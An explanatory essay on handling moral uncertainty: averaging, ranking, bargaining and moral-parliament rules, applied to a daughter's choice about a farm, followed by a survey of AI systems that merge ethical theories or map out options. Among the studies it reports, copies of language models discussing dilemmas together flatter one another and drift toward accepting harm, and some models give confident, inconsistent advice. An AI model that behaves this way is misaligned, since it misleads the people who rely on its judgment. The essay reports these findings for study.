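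Scoring both consequentialism and duty from 0 to 10 implicitly assumes that the worst option is equally bad under each. A deontologist might object that betraying a dying father is far worse than anything a consequentialist sees in the case, and multiply duty's scores by ten. The order of options under duty stays the same, but the expected choiceworthiness of keeping the farm rises to 35.5, compared with 29.3 for leasing and 5.5 for selling. The daughter should now keep the farm, even though her credences have not changed.

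Keeping wins once the multiplier is just over four, selling wins below about 0.29, and the lease wins in between. The multiplier doesn't affect the Borda count, which uses only the order of the options. The Nash formula also gives the same answer, because the multiplier scales every option's product by the same factor. In the parliament, the duty delegates would now value the lottery at 52.5 and the lease at 70, so they would still accept the deal.

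One way philosophers have tried to find the right multiplier is to look for values that the theories share. If the brother's health matters in both theories, a year of his life can serve as a shared unit. This works for theories with overlapping values, such as two forms of consequentialism, but helps little in comparing utilitarianism with Kantianism. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest that many theories place their options on a single scale of choiceworthiness. Critics doubt that rival theories use the same scale, and ask how anyone could find out. The tenfold version of duty is what MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call an amplification, a theory that gives the same verdicts as another but with higher stakes. No example could show which version is correct, because the two agree about every case.

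The problem grows worse when a theory is improbable. A decision rule is fanatical if a theory with very low credence can determine the decision just because the stakes it assigns are enormous. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, illustrate this with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand one. The robot gives utilitarianism a credence of 0.99 and, under that theory, scores the left room at −1 and the right at −2. It gives a form of deontology a credence of 0.01 and, under that theory, scores the left room at −10,000 and the right at −1,000, because the person on the right is in plain danger. Weighted by credence, the averages are −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so the robot goes right,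 even though it gives only 1% credence to the theory that favours that room.

Some sensitivity to stakes is still desirable. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) describes someone who could lie to avoid a trivial awkwardness. This person gives two thirds of her credence to utilitarianism, under which the lie is slightly better, and one third to Kantian ethics, under which it is a serious wrong. Most people would advise her to tell the truth. It is difficult to let a possible serious wrong outweigh a trivial benefit without also letting an outlandish theory determine the decision.

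Baker finds problems with each of the main remedies. Capping a theory's scores would stop high-stakes theories from dominating, but some theories have no natural limit. If it is good to save one child, it seems just as good to save another, however many are already safe. Ignoring theories that we know to be false would help only if we knew that every high-stakes theory was false, and hardly anyone can claim to know that an absolute ban on murder is false. The third remedy, normalisation, rescales the theories so that equal credence brings equal influence. Baker imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe to people in poverty and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski* that teaches people to take it easy. Normalisation would give her as much reason to spend an afternoon bowling as to support famine relief.

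An advisor could also ignore very small credences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any cut-off looks arbitrary and that many small risks can add up to a large one. Szabo and colleagues recommend replacing the average with the median or with a trimmed average, which drops the extremes. They prove that the median is never fanatical. The robot would then compare −1 with −2 and enter the left room. The daughter would choose the lease, whose median score is 7, against 6 for selling and 2 for keeping, and would still choose it if duty's scores rose tenfold. But when there are only two theories, the median is the score under the more probable one, so the rule amounts to following the favourite theory.

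The parliament resists fanaticism because credence alone determines the number of seats, so a theory gains no delegates by treating every decision as a catastrophe. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that this protection comes with a risk of inconsistency. Suppose three equally probable theories rank three options in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so someone who consulted the parliament about two options at a time could keep switching without ever settling on one. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's finding that any way of handling uncertainty is either reckless about tiny chances, too timid about large gains, or inconsistent in this way. The Nash formula only partly prevents fanaticism, since with an unfavourable fallback it too can let a theory with 1% credence determine the decision.

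### Where the credences come from

Few people could say whether their credence in care ethics is 0.25 or 0.15. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, counts assigning such probabilities to moral claims among the most serious worries about the approach. It is also unclear whether the rules should use the credences a person has or those her evidence supports, which may differ a great deal if, for example, she has never read Kant.

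The credences often do not need to be exact. With the scores in the table, the daughter's credence in consequentialism would have to rise from 0.40 to about 0.62 before selling had the highest expected choiceworthiness, if her credences in the other two theories shrank in proportion. Keeping would rank highest only if her credence in duty reached about 0.69. An advisor could report these limits, so that she only has to decide whether her credences are close to them. Under the favourite-theory rule, by contrast, moving three percentage points from consequentialism to duty would change the recommendation from selling to not selling.

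That rule also depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine a person who is 90% confident in utilitarianism and 10% confident in egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests. If her utilitarian credence is spread over ten slightly different versions at 9% each, egoism becomes her favourite theory. Similarly, if the daughter divided consequentialism into two versions at 0.20 each, duty would lead at 0.35 and she would keep the farm. Splitting a theory doesn't change the result under averaging, the Borda count, the Nash formula or the parliament, provided that the two versions give the same scores. In the parliament, for example, the two versions would still have forty delegates between them.

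A moral parliament's decisions still depend on which theories get seats. A parliament without Confucian delegates cannot represent filial piety, however fair its voting rule. The designer's credences also determine how much influence each included tradition has.

### Deals across several decisions

A theory with few seats can gain influence by conceding on issues that matter little to it. In Bostrom's example, a person gives 90% credence to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism. He lives selfishly most of the time because the utilitarian delegates trade away their votes on everyday matters, but in return he donates part of his income to reducing the risk of human extinction.

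In *The parliamentary model as the correct ethical model*, Sotala describes making decisions this way. One part of his mind wanted children very much, while several others had mild doubts but agreed in exchange for its support on other issues. Sotala goes further than Bostrom and leans towards treating the parliament as the correct ethical theory itself, on the grounds that the brain contains several competing systems of value. On that view, there is no true theory for the delegates to be uncertain about, so the seats would have to represent something other than probability.

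Such trades depend on which decisions the delegates consider together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. Her credence is split equally between a utilitarian theory, under which the donation matters much more, and common-sense morality, under which the killing matters much more. If she applies the Nash formula to each choice separately, she should toss a coin both times. If she applies it to both together, she should follow common-sense morality on the killing and the utilitarian theory on the donation. She then refuses to kill and gives the money to preventing extinction, an outcome that scores 9 out of a possible 10 under both theories.

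Ideally, the parliament would consider every decision of a lifetime together, but this is impossible in practice, so Newberry and Ord suggest convening it for fairly well-defined decisions with real moral stakes. An AI advisor usually hears about one problem at a time, which limits the bargains delegates can make. When the daughter asks only about the farm, the duty delegates have nothing else to trade. If the advisor knew she also had to decide who would look after her mother, it could find bargains that cover both decisions.

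### Delegates who will not bargain

Some moral views seem to forbid the trade itself. A strict Kantian delegate might think it wrong to vote for a slightly broken promise, even in exchange for a better chance of avoiding a fully broken one. If the 35 duty delegates vote to keep the farm and refuse to negotiate, the other two groups cannot make a deal that benefits both, because moving votes between selling and leasing helps one group and hurts the other. The vote is then 40 for selling, 35 for keeping and 25 for leasing, so the farm is sold, which the duty delegates consider the worst result.

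A defender of the parliament can say that the same thing happens to delegates who refuse to compromise in any legislature. The Kantian can answer that she never agreed to judge her vote morally by its results. If the designer instead makes the duty delegates negotiate, the parliament works better, but the delegates no longer quite represent their theory. Absolute prohibitions are even harder to handle with expected choiceworthiness. If breaking a promise scores minus infinity, any credence above zero in the prohibition rules out a sale that would break one. If the programmer chooses a large finite number instead, that number may decide the case.

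### Which compromises people endorse

Most of these arguments rest on what philosophers find intuitive. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested other people's intuitions about adding and multiplying, although their participants judged between groups of people and not between moral theories. Participants had to pick the "best compromise" from three proposals that a health department was considering. The proposals would affect three equally large groups, for instance by lowering the cost of a medical visit. In one scenario, a proposal would save one group $1 and the other two $101 each, while another would save every group $51. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

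When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, people mostly chose the one with the highest product. Without any visual aid, they chose it in 116 of 216 responses, the proposal with the highest sum in 37, and the third proposal in the remaining 63. With charts, they chose the proposal with the highest product in 145 to 165 of 216 responses, depending on the chart. They mostly chose it even when the chart displayed the sum as an area, which should have favoured the proposal with the highest sum. The product also did better than a rule based only on the worst-off group, and better than sums with a penalty for inequality.

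The result supports bargaining rules as a description of what people call a compromise, but it does not show that a compromise is the right choice. Asking for the best compromise also partly suggests that nobody should be left with $1. All participants were adults in the United States. The two rules often agree. They gave different results in 17% of the randomly generated scenarios and in 15% of nearly 99,000 cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists the values for and against an action, but in only about 1% of the cases in two other data sets.

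Moore and colleagues put the same questions to several language models, and GPT-4 did best. It preferred the product even more strongly than people did. But in many of the scenarios where both rules favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 chose that proposal no more often than chance, while people usually chose it. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that is long out of date, so its errors are weak evidence about current models.

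### A parliament that anyone can configure

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built the Moral Parliament Tool, a website where donors can fill a parliament with delegates and see how it distributes money. The delegates represent worldviews, each defined by how much it values different beneficiaries (humans, mammals, fish and so on), present and future individuals, preventing harm versus creating benefits, kinds of value such as pleasure or justice, and taking risks. The tool includes 19 hypothetical charitable projects, described in the same terms. It scores each project under each worldview based on how well the two match and on the project's likely scale. The user sets the number of delegates and picks a rule for combining their judgments.

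The researchers modelled one parliament on the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. In a 2019 survey of the movement, about two thirds of respondents identified as utilitarians and only 3.5% as deontologists. The parliament divided money among nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. It did this several times with the same delegates and projects, and only the rule for reaching a decision changed. The favourite-theory rule gave the money to preventing catastrophes. Maximising expected choiceworthiness divided it between shrimp welfare and reducing risks from AI, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting and Nash bargaining spread it widely.

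Factual guesses also affect the outcome. When the researchers gave a campaign to raise awareness of threats to human survival ten times its original scale, it became a favourite under expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining but not under approval voting. To isolate moral disagreement, Rethink Priorities' *Navigating bioethical disagreements* gives all the projects in its public health parliament roughly the same scale.

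Defining a delegate takes a lot of interpretation. The tool's Kantian delegate, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals, values justice but not pleasure, and avoids risk. Many Kantians would reject at least part of this description. Rethink Priorities concedes that deontologists may care more about what is permissible than about how much value an action has, and may behave differently from consequentialists in a parliament.

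Someone who is unsure about morality may also be unsure which rule to use for handling that uncertainty, and then needs a rule for choosing among rules, and so on. Weatherson thinks this regress defeats the whole project. Others reply that accounting for some of one's uncertainty is better than accounting for none, and the economist Philip Trammell has shown that, under fairly strong assumptions, the rankings converge at higher levels of the regress. The regress may not matter much in the daughter's case, because averaging, ranking and bargaining all select the lease unless someone changes the scale on which duty counts.

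## AI systems that merge several moral perspectives into one answer

The daughter could calculate the answer from the credences and scores herself, but few people with a sick brother would. Software could do the calculation and tell her to take the lease. She would have usable advice before the first hospital bill arrived, without having to learn moral philosophy, and the advice would draw on several theories.

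Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, argue for merging moral theories partly because experts disagree about which is correct. Philosophers in a 2020 survey split almost evenly among consequentialism (32%), deontology (31%) and virtue ethics (37%), so whichever theory a designer chose, most experts would think the choice mistaken. Merging also lets engineers and officials who disagree about ethics work on the same system. It gives some protection against common moral mistakes, which an advisor trained only on ordinary people's judgments will repeat.

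Researchers have used several methods to build or design AI systems that merge moral perspectives. Some of these systems answer people's questions, and others guide the behaviour of a robot or a simulated driver. A method that works well for guiding a robot may work badly for advising people.

### Combining scores from each theory

Takeshita and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model, DeBERTa-v3, on examples meant to reflect utilitarianism, duty and virtue. Each copy scored actions in its own way. The virtue copy, for instance, chose from a list of 695 character words the one that best fitted the action, and the score was how positive or negative that word is. The program gave the theories equal credence, divided each theory's scores by their standard deviation, and added them up. This method is called expected choiceworthiness with normalisation. Because of the division,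 multiplying all of duty's scores by ten would not change the program's advice.

On short everyday cases, the merged verdict matched ordinary people's judgments 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the single theories. This gain may not be evidence for pluralism, because combining imperfect classifiers of almost any kind tends to cancel some of their errors. Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu (2026), in *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, merged five classifiers on the same collection of cases. The five differed only in technique, and none represented a moral theory, yet the best combination reached 93.3%, compared with 89.7% for the best single classifier. The collection also leaves out controversial questions, where merging should help most.

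Takeshita and colleagues meant their program to support people's decisions, so they asked three doctoral students in philosophy to judge it as an advisor. The students compared it with Delphi, an earlier system trained on ordinary people's judgments. The two did about equally well. The program's merged verdicts agreed with the students' own in 14 of 16 pairs of actions, and Delphi's agreed in 13. But two of the three students thought neither system would help a non-expert, and all three thought neither would help an expert, because neither gave reasons. A current chatbot could easily give reasons, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest.

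*Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making* (Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan, 2025) presents AMULED, a system for steering an agent (a program that acts in a simulated world). The agent first learns its task by trial and error. GPT-4o-mini then judges the agent's possible moves from five moral standpoints: consequentialism, duty, virtue, care and social justice. For each standpoint, it gives every move a belief score, and the scores add up to 1. AMULED merges the five sets of scores into a reward, then trains the agent again, penalizing it for straying too far from what it had already learned.

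The merging method comes from engineering, where several sensors may report on the same machine. It relies on Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical account of how to combine evidence. When every belief concerns a single option, as here, the theory's basic rule multiplies the beliefs and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. Suppose two perspectives each give 0.6 to leasing the farm, 0.2 to selling it and 0.2 to keeping it. The products are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, so leasing ends up with 0.82. An average would have left it at 0.6. Before combining anything, AMULED measures how far each pair of perspectives diverges:

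divergence = H((m₁ + m₂) ÷ 2) − ½H(m₁) − ½H(m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two sets of beliefs, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of beliefs is spread. The divergence is zero when the two sets are identical. A perspective that conflicts with the others gets less weight.

Both steps suit sensors better than moral theories. A thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken, but a moral theory that disagrees with four others may be right. Agreement among sensors is also strong evidence because they usually fail independently, whereas all five of AMULED's perspectives come from one language model, GPT-4o-mini. An error in how the model interprets the situation can therefore appear in all five, and the multiplication makes the result look more certain.

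In one test of AMULED, a robot had to cross an eight-by-eight grid to fetch milk, calming five crying babies on the way without waking six sleeping ones. The agent learned to do this almost perfectly, but a reward that the researchers wrote by hand worked better, partly because GPT-4o-mini sometimes applied moral theory sensibly but misread the layout of the room. In the other test, a driver had to avoid collisions, change lanes rarely and rescue stranded grandmothers. AMULED balanced these goals better than the alternatives. Hardly anyone would dispute the goals in either game, so neither game tests how the system handles moral disagreement.

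To advise the daughter, AMULED would have to accept options described in her own words and show her its reasons. GPT-4o-mini already explains its thinking before it gives the numbers, as instructed, but AMULED uses only the numbers.

### Merging written answers

Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, trained five copies of a chatbot, each to favour one of five values that psychologists use to describe moral intuitions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Every copy answers the user's question. Another model, the aggregator, then writes a single reply based on the five answers and the user's moral profile, a list of numbers for how strongly the user holds each value. They trained the aggregator on about 91,000 examples in which people had corrected a chatbot's answer to a moral question.

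The system's replies shared more words and phrases with the human-corrected answers than those of any rival in the test. Llama 2, an ordinary chatbot, scored worst when it was given the same five answers and told to combine them, below even the versions of Llama 2 that never saw those answers. Wu and colleagues similarly found that, with newer software, a direct blend of whole answers scored slightly below the best single copy. Simply asking a chatbot to "combine these views" may therefore reduce quality.

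Wu and colleagues break the answers into separate moral claims before merging them. Their program pairs the claims and scores every pair on each of the five values. It then combines the five sets of scores in 104 different ways, keeps the five most diverse results and repeats the process for up to six rounds. The top pair becomes the reply. These replies scored 0.910 on similarity in meaning to the human-corrected answers. Dognin and colleagues' approach scored 0.875, a debate among the five copies 0.870 and the best single copy 0.866.

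The lead is less impressive because when Wu and colleagues picked a pair of claims at random, the reply still scored 0.883, ahead of Dognin and colleagues' approach and the debate. Using two top pairs instead of one lowered the score to 0.894. Short replies tend to score higher because the human-corrected answers are mostly short, and a reply built from two claims has little room for disagreement. No users have judged the replies, which Wu and colleagues say is an essential test.

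For real advice, someone would also have to find out the daughter's profile. In Dognin and colleagues' experiment, the profile came from labels in the data. If her profile put loyalty first, the answer would reflect loyalty and she would have little reason to question that value. Lara and Deckers raised this objection to advisors that work from the user's own principles.

### Consensus among models, and mixtures of theories

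*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines moral ratings from different language models but keeps the ethical theories separate. The study used 42,501 personal dilemmas from Reddit, which GPT-4o-mini first summarised in neutral language. Eight models each rated, from 0 to 1, how acceptable the conduct was according to justice, virtue, duty, utilitarianism and common sense.

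The merging method assumes that a good model rates acceptable conduct near 1 and unacceptable conduct near 0. It uses all the ratings to estimate the probability that the conduct in each case is acceptable. It then uses these estimates to measure how sharply and consistently each model separates the two kinds of conduct. Models that do this better get more weight in the next round of estimates, and the cycle repeats until the numbers stabilize.

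The method judges each model's reliability only against the group. Four of the eight models belonged to Meta's Llama family, so a quirk of that family could easily be mistaken for consensus. Yuan and colleagues accept that dilemmas of this kind rarely have an objectively correct answer, and say that they seek "coherence over correctness". But they also retrain models that stray far from the consensus, by adjusting how those models represent words such as "deontology". They distinguish a reasonable minority view from a misunderstanding of the theory, but a model's distance from the consensus cannot show which it has.

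Their system produces reference scores for comparing and correcting models, so it does not advise people or steer agents. If the daughter submitted a plan to sell, she would get five scores, one for each theory. An advisor would have to compare the sale with the lease and explain the scores.

Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, describe a case as a mixture of consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology, with shares that add up to 1. Their classifier also chooses among 15 narrower theories, including Stoic ethics, Confucian ethics and the view that duties come from God's commands. They trained it on 450 cases, 30 for each narrower theory, and it was 88.89% accurate. Most of the material came from online forums, but where the researchers found too few cases for a theory, they had the chatbot DeepSeek write more from a description of it. These generated cases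 may well be easier to classify than real people's stories.

A mixture of this kind identifies which theories best explain the reasoning in a text. It could show the daughter that her account of the problem rests mostly on duty. It would not determine what she should do, because Aijaz and colleagues let the user or the designer choose which theory to use for the verdict.

### Automated parliaments

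In a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler replace the imagined delegates of Newberry and Ord's moral parliament with AI models. Each delegate has one model that writes answers, one that edits them and one that scores them. In the farm case, the duty delegate might write "keep the farm", and the consequentialist and care delegates would then edit that answer in turn. The delegates would edit each other's answers in the same way. Every delegate would then score every edited answer from 0 to 1, and the answer with the highest total, weighted by credence, would win.

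The last step uses the averaging rule again, so the compromise must come from the editing. During training, an editor gets rewards when its version rates well under its own theory and across the whole parliament. It also gets a bonus when its version has the highest total, but only if its own theory rates that version well enough. Without this condition, an editor could win by abandoning its theory. Some answers may be impossible to edit into a compromise. If a deontologist receives "pull the lever, sacrificing one life to save five", adding a sentence can't remove the killing, and the edited answer may contradict itself.

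Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 example answers with human scores for duty, utilitarianism and virtue, then asked for scores on 20 more. Their errors were 35%, 72% and 64% lower than those of versions that saw no examples and gave one overall score. The comparison favored the versions that saw examples, because one overall score can't come close to all three human scores when they differ widely. For example, an answer saying that lying to prevent harm is acceptable has human scores of 0 for duty, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for virtue.

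The proposal aims to produce better answers to moral questions and to restrain AI systems that might otherwise act harmfully. An advisor would suit the first aim, and the daughter could use the record of edits to see what each delegate added or removed. But the quality of the advice will be unknown until someone tests the editing.

### How discussion moves the answer

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores that go into it, but the result of a discussion can fall outside that range. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models judge differently in groups. They used GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and QwQ, all of which now have successors. Each model rated the conduct in a set of moral dilemmas from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), first alone and then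 in groups of two or three identical copies. The copies talked for six rounds to try to reach a consensus, and then each gave a private final rating.

The groups were more willing to accept harm for a greater benefit. Across all the dilemmas, the shift was 0.31 on the logit scale, so the odds of a rating above any given point rose by about 36%. In personal dilemmas, where someone harms a victim directly, for example by pushing one person to save five, the shift was 0.594 and the odds rose by about 81%. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as those about flipping a switch. Groups of two and three did not differ significantly. Gemma 3's ratings shifted most (1.65) and GPT-4.1's least (0.57), and GPT-4.1's shifted significantly only in groups of three.

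In one published discussion, two copies of an AI model consider a parent in wartime who must hand over one of two children for lethal experiments or lose both. The first copy rates handing over a child at 2, and the second, after reading this rating, gives a 3. Each then praises the other's thoughtfulness and finds another reason for leniency. The ratings rise to 4 and then stay at 5, and neither copy makes a sustained case for refusing to choose.

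Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because people in groups pay more attention to consequences. The models followed no common pattern. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so did the most good, while Llama 3.3 also became more accepting of some actions with the worst outcomes. The cause of the models' shift is less certain than the shift itself. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that some models became more impartial between people, but most of their figures for individual models are in the opposite direction.

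These groups contained copies of one model with no assigned theories, so a parliament whose duty delegate resists changing its position might behave differently. Keshmirian and colleagues propose testing this by giving group members different starting positions. The effect may also be absent in cases like the daughter's, which involve no direct physical harm. Still, a designer who lets delegates talk should compare their answer with the one they would have given separately. A change is not necessarily for the worse, since people discuss things partly to change their minds, but someone should check whether good arguments produced it.

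### When every theory prefers the option that loses

Most of these systems give each moral theory a fixed weight when they compare options. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the weights should depend on the situation and even on the option. Consequentialist reasoning needs forecasts, which a machine makes badly when it has little time or information, while a rule such as "help anyone in immediate danger" needs none. But rules work poorly in situations that the people who wrote them did not foresee, such as when an ambulance has to enter a park where vehicles are banned.

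Adjusting the weights in this way can violate the weak Pareto principle. The principle requires that if every theory ranks one option above another, the merged ranking does too. Szabo and Modgil illustrate the problem with another firefighting robot, this time in a hospital in a blockaded country. The room on the left holds scarce insulin, and a patient lies unconscious in the room on the right. The robot consults two theories:

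| Theory | Initial credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism, which calculates the results of each act | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates otherwise | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |

Both theories favour the left room. But the robot has so little computing power that it cuts the weight of any judgment based on a forecast to a tenth. For the left room, both theories depend on forecasts, so after rescaling the credences are still 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, two-level utilitarianism has a rule about saving lives and keeps its full weight. The credences there become 0.13 and 0.87. The totals are

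left: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2

right: 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61

and the robot goes right. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of merging rules, including expected choiceworthiness.

They compare the result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the total. Suppose one university department admits 9 of 10 women and 72 of 90 men, while another admits 27 of 90 women and 2 of 10 men. Women have the higher admission rate in both departments, 90% to 80% in the first and 30% to 20% in the second. Yet overall, the university admits 74% of the men and only 36% of the women, because most women applied to the department that rejects most applicants. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to the departments, and the right room gets most of its assessment from the theory that gives higher scores.

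Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is acceptable once context matters. However, their example depends on an arbitrary choice of how to write the scores. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, the left room still scores one point higher under that theory, but the totals become 1 and 0, so the robot goes left. With fixed credences, such a subtraction never changes the ranking.

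An advisor could avoid the problem by accounting for the doubt in the scores. If the farm's tenant might leave after a year, the advisor should lower the consequentialist score for the lease and could leave the credences unchanged. Otherwise, it might tell the daughter to sell even though every perspective favoured the lease.

### What a merged answer hides

In the farm case, the lease had an expected choiceworthiness of 7.25, from scores of 7, 7 and 8. An option that scored 10 for consequentialism, 10 for duty and −1 for care would also total 7.25. If the daughter saw only the total, she could not tell whether the option was a compromise acceptable under every perspective or a plan that was wrong under one of them. Dognin and colleagues' aggregator is even less transparent, because it turns five answers and a profile directly into text, and nobody can tell how much loyalty counted in the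 result.

The software can display each theory's verdict alongside the merged answer. Takeshita and colleagues expected the separate verdicts of their three theories to serve as an explanation, but the students wanted to know the reasons for each verdict. Displaying the verdicts also misleads users if the theories are labelled wrongly. The "utilitarian" scores were based on examples that recorded how well off one person in a sentence was, whereas utilitarianism considers the wellbeing of everyone affected.

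When delegates have talked to each other, the user needs to see their opening ratings as well as their final votes. In the case of the parent in wartime, the final votes alone would show two ratings of 5 and no dissent, so the user wouldn't learn that both copies had initially disapproved.

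## Laying out the options without a verdict

A map of options would show the daughter the disagreement that a merged answer can hide, and leave the choice to her.

### Why leave out the verdict

One reason to give no verdict is that the decision is hers. She will have to live with the result, answer to her relatives for it and perhaps look after her brother. She also knows things she could hardly put into a prompt, such as how her father sounded when he asked for the promise. If the advisor lays out the options instead of recommending a sale, it can let her judge how much such things matter and doesn't have to guess.

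Laying out the options also shows the drawbacks of each one. If the daughter knows beforehand that the lease raises less money than a sale, or that some of her relatives might think she had partly broken her word, she can try to reduce those drawbacks, or at least explain to an uncle why she accepted them.

There may also be no single right answer. Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, argues that conflicting choices can all be morally acceptable in the same case. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and loyalty are all real, often conflict and can't be measured on a common scale. Some choices remain wrong for everyone, so this is not relativism. If the farm case is like this, a confident verdict would misdescribe it. Yaacov thinks his approach also suits people who believe that every dilemma has one correct answer, since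 neither they nor a machine will usually have the time and information to be sure what it is.

The case for a map is weaker when only one option is defensible, and many users simply want an answer.

### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

Political scientists call the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time the Overton window. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, borrowed the term for one of three ways in which an AI model can be pluralistic. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Designers may add restrictions, for instance on safety grounds. The window W(x) for a question x is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if

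M(x) = W(x)

so that its output includes every reasonable answer and no unreasonable ones. A single reply can meet this standard by bringing all of those answers together. Advice is one of the main uses they had in mind, because language models often gave confident but inconsistent advice that affected users' judgment.

A model has steerable pluralism if it can answer faithfully from whatever view the user requests. The AI mentors that Volkman and Gabriels propose would need this ability. But a broad label such as "Confucian" may lead the model to answer with a stereotype.

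Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen population would. If half of them would lease the farm, 30% would sell it and 20% would keep it, the model should recommend leasing in half of its replies, selling in 30% and keeping the farm in 20%. This is useful to researchers simulating a survey, but it is a poor way to advise one person, because the daughter asks once and would in effect get a randomly chosen answer.

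An Overton-pluralistic reply is similar to a map of options, but it could report what several groups think about the farm without describing the downsides of any option. A map needs the same range of views, organized around the choices available to the daughter.

A model can also seem more pluralistic than it is by inventing views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore pair two measures:

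coverage = supported views in the reply ÷ all views that people support

validity = supported views in the reply ÷ all views in the reply

If people hold six views about the farm and the advisor lists eight, five of which match, its coverage is 83% (5/6) and its validity is 63% (5/8). Listing more views can raise coverage but lower validity. Researchers have done little of this work. Wu and Bodhwani classified studies available by mid-October 2026 according to the kind of pluralism and whose views served as the standard. Only 4 of the 38 entries concerned Overton pluralism, and none of those checked whether replies covered the views of a particular country or social group.

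### Listing what is at stake

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) presents Kaleido, the software closest to a map of options. Kaleido takes a description of an action and lists the values, rights and duties that bear on it. It labels each one as supporting the action, opposing it, or doing either depending on the context. For example, if the action is lying to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes it and the friend's well-being supports it.

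Kaleido generates 100 candidates, scores each for relevance, drops the irrelevant and repetitive ones, and usually keeps about eight. It assesses one action at a time, so the daughter would have to run it separately for selling, keeping and leasing.

Kaleido learned from 31,000 situations that people had typed into a public demonstration of Delphi, an earlier system. GPT-4 wrote 218,000 values, rights and duties for these situations. In a sample of these, all three annotators approved of 91%. When the researchers asked annotators what GPT-4 had missed, they suggested something only 0.35% of the time. The researchers also recruited 613 annotators from varied backgrounds and found no significant differences between social groups, though all 613 lived in the United States.

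These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because approving a list is easier than noticing what it omits. Kaleido's relevance scores also correlated only weakly (0.25 to 0.31) with the share of people who found a consideration relevant. This is unsurprising, since the scores mostly predict what GPT-4 would have listed.

In one published example, Kaleido lists rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and the duty to follow traffic laws as considerations against "driving at the maximum speed of the road". This looks like a mistake if the driver is keeping to the speed limit, and all three give the same reason. Such repetition makes one side of a map look stronger than it is.

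The repetition would do more damage if Kaleido gave a verdict, which it can do by adding up its list:

verdict on an action = sum over considerations of (relevance × support or opposition)

A user can see how much each consideration contributes and set any of them to zero, but a reason that appears under three names counts three times. When the considerations pointed in different directions, people were more likely to find the situation ambiguous or controversial. An advisor could make better use of the same calculation by treating such conflicts as a sign that a question needs a map of the options.

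A system built to find reasons on both sides might also invent a case for something terrible. To check this, Sorensen and colleagues wrote descriptions of ten plainly bad and ten plainly good actions. Kaleido generated no reasons for the bad ones or against the good ones, but twenty extreme cases are too few to rule the problem out.

### Summarising what several communities think

Kaleido mostly offers the kind of considerations GPT-4 would produce. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) draws its perspectives from communities instead. The system uses six copies of a small language model, each trained further on news or social media from the political left, centre or right. Each copy comments on the user's question, and a larger model summarises the comments in one reply. The same models can also provide the other two kinds of pluralism. For a steerable answer, the larger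 model picks the comment that best fits the requested view. For a distributional one, it answers the question once using each comment, and the system weights the results by each community's share of the population.

Feng and colleagues tested the summaries by counting how many of the values on Value Kaleidoscope's lists they included. Their system improved this coverage by 68.5% on average, but it was still low, at about 29% with ChatGPT as the summariser and 15% with Llama 2. Coverage rose to 38% and 25% when the researchers added copies trained on cultural norms from different continents. Telling a model to reflect diverse values worked less reliably than their system and often produced a stiff "on the one hand, on the other" reply.

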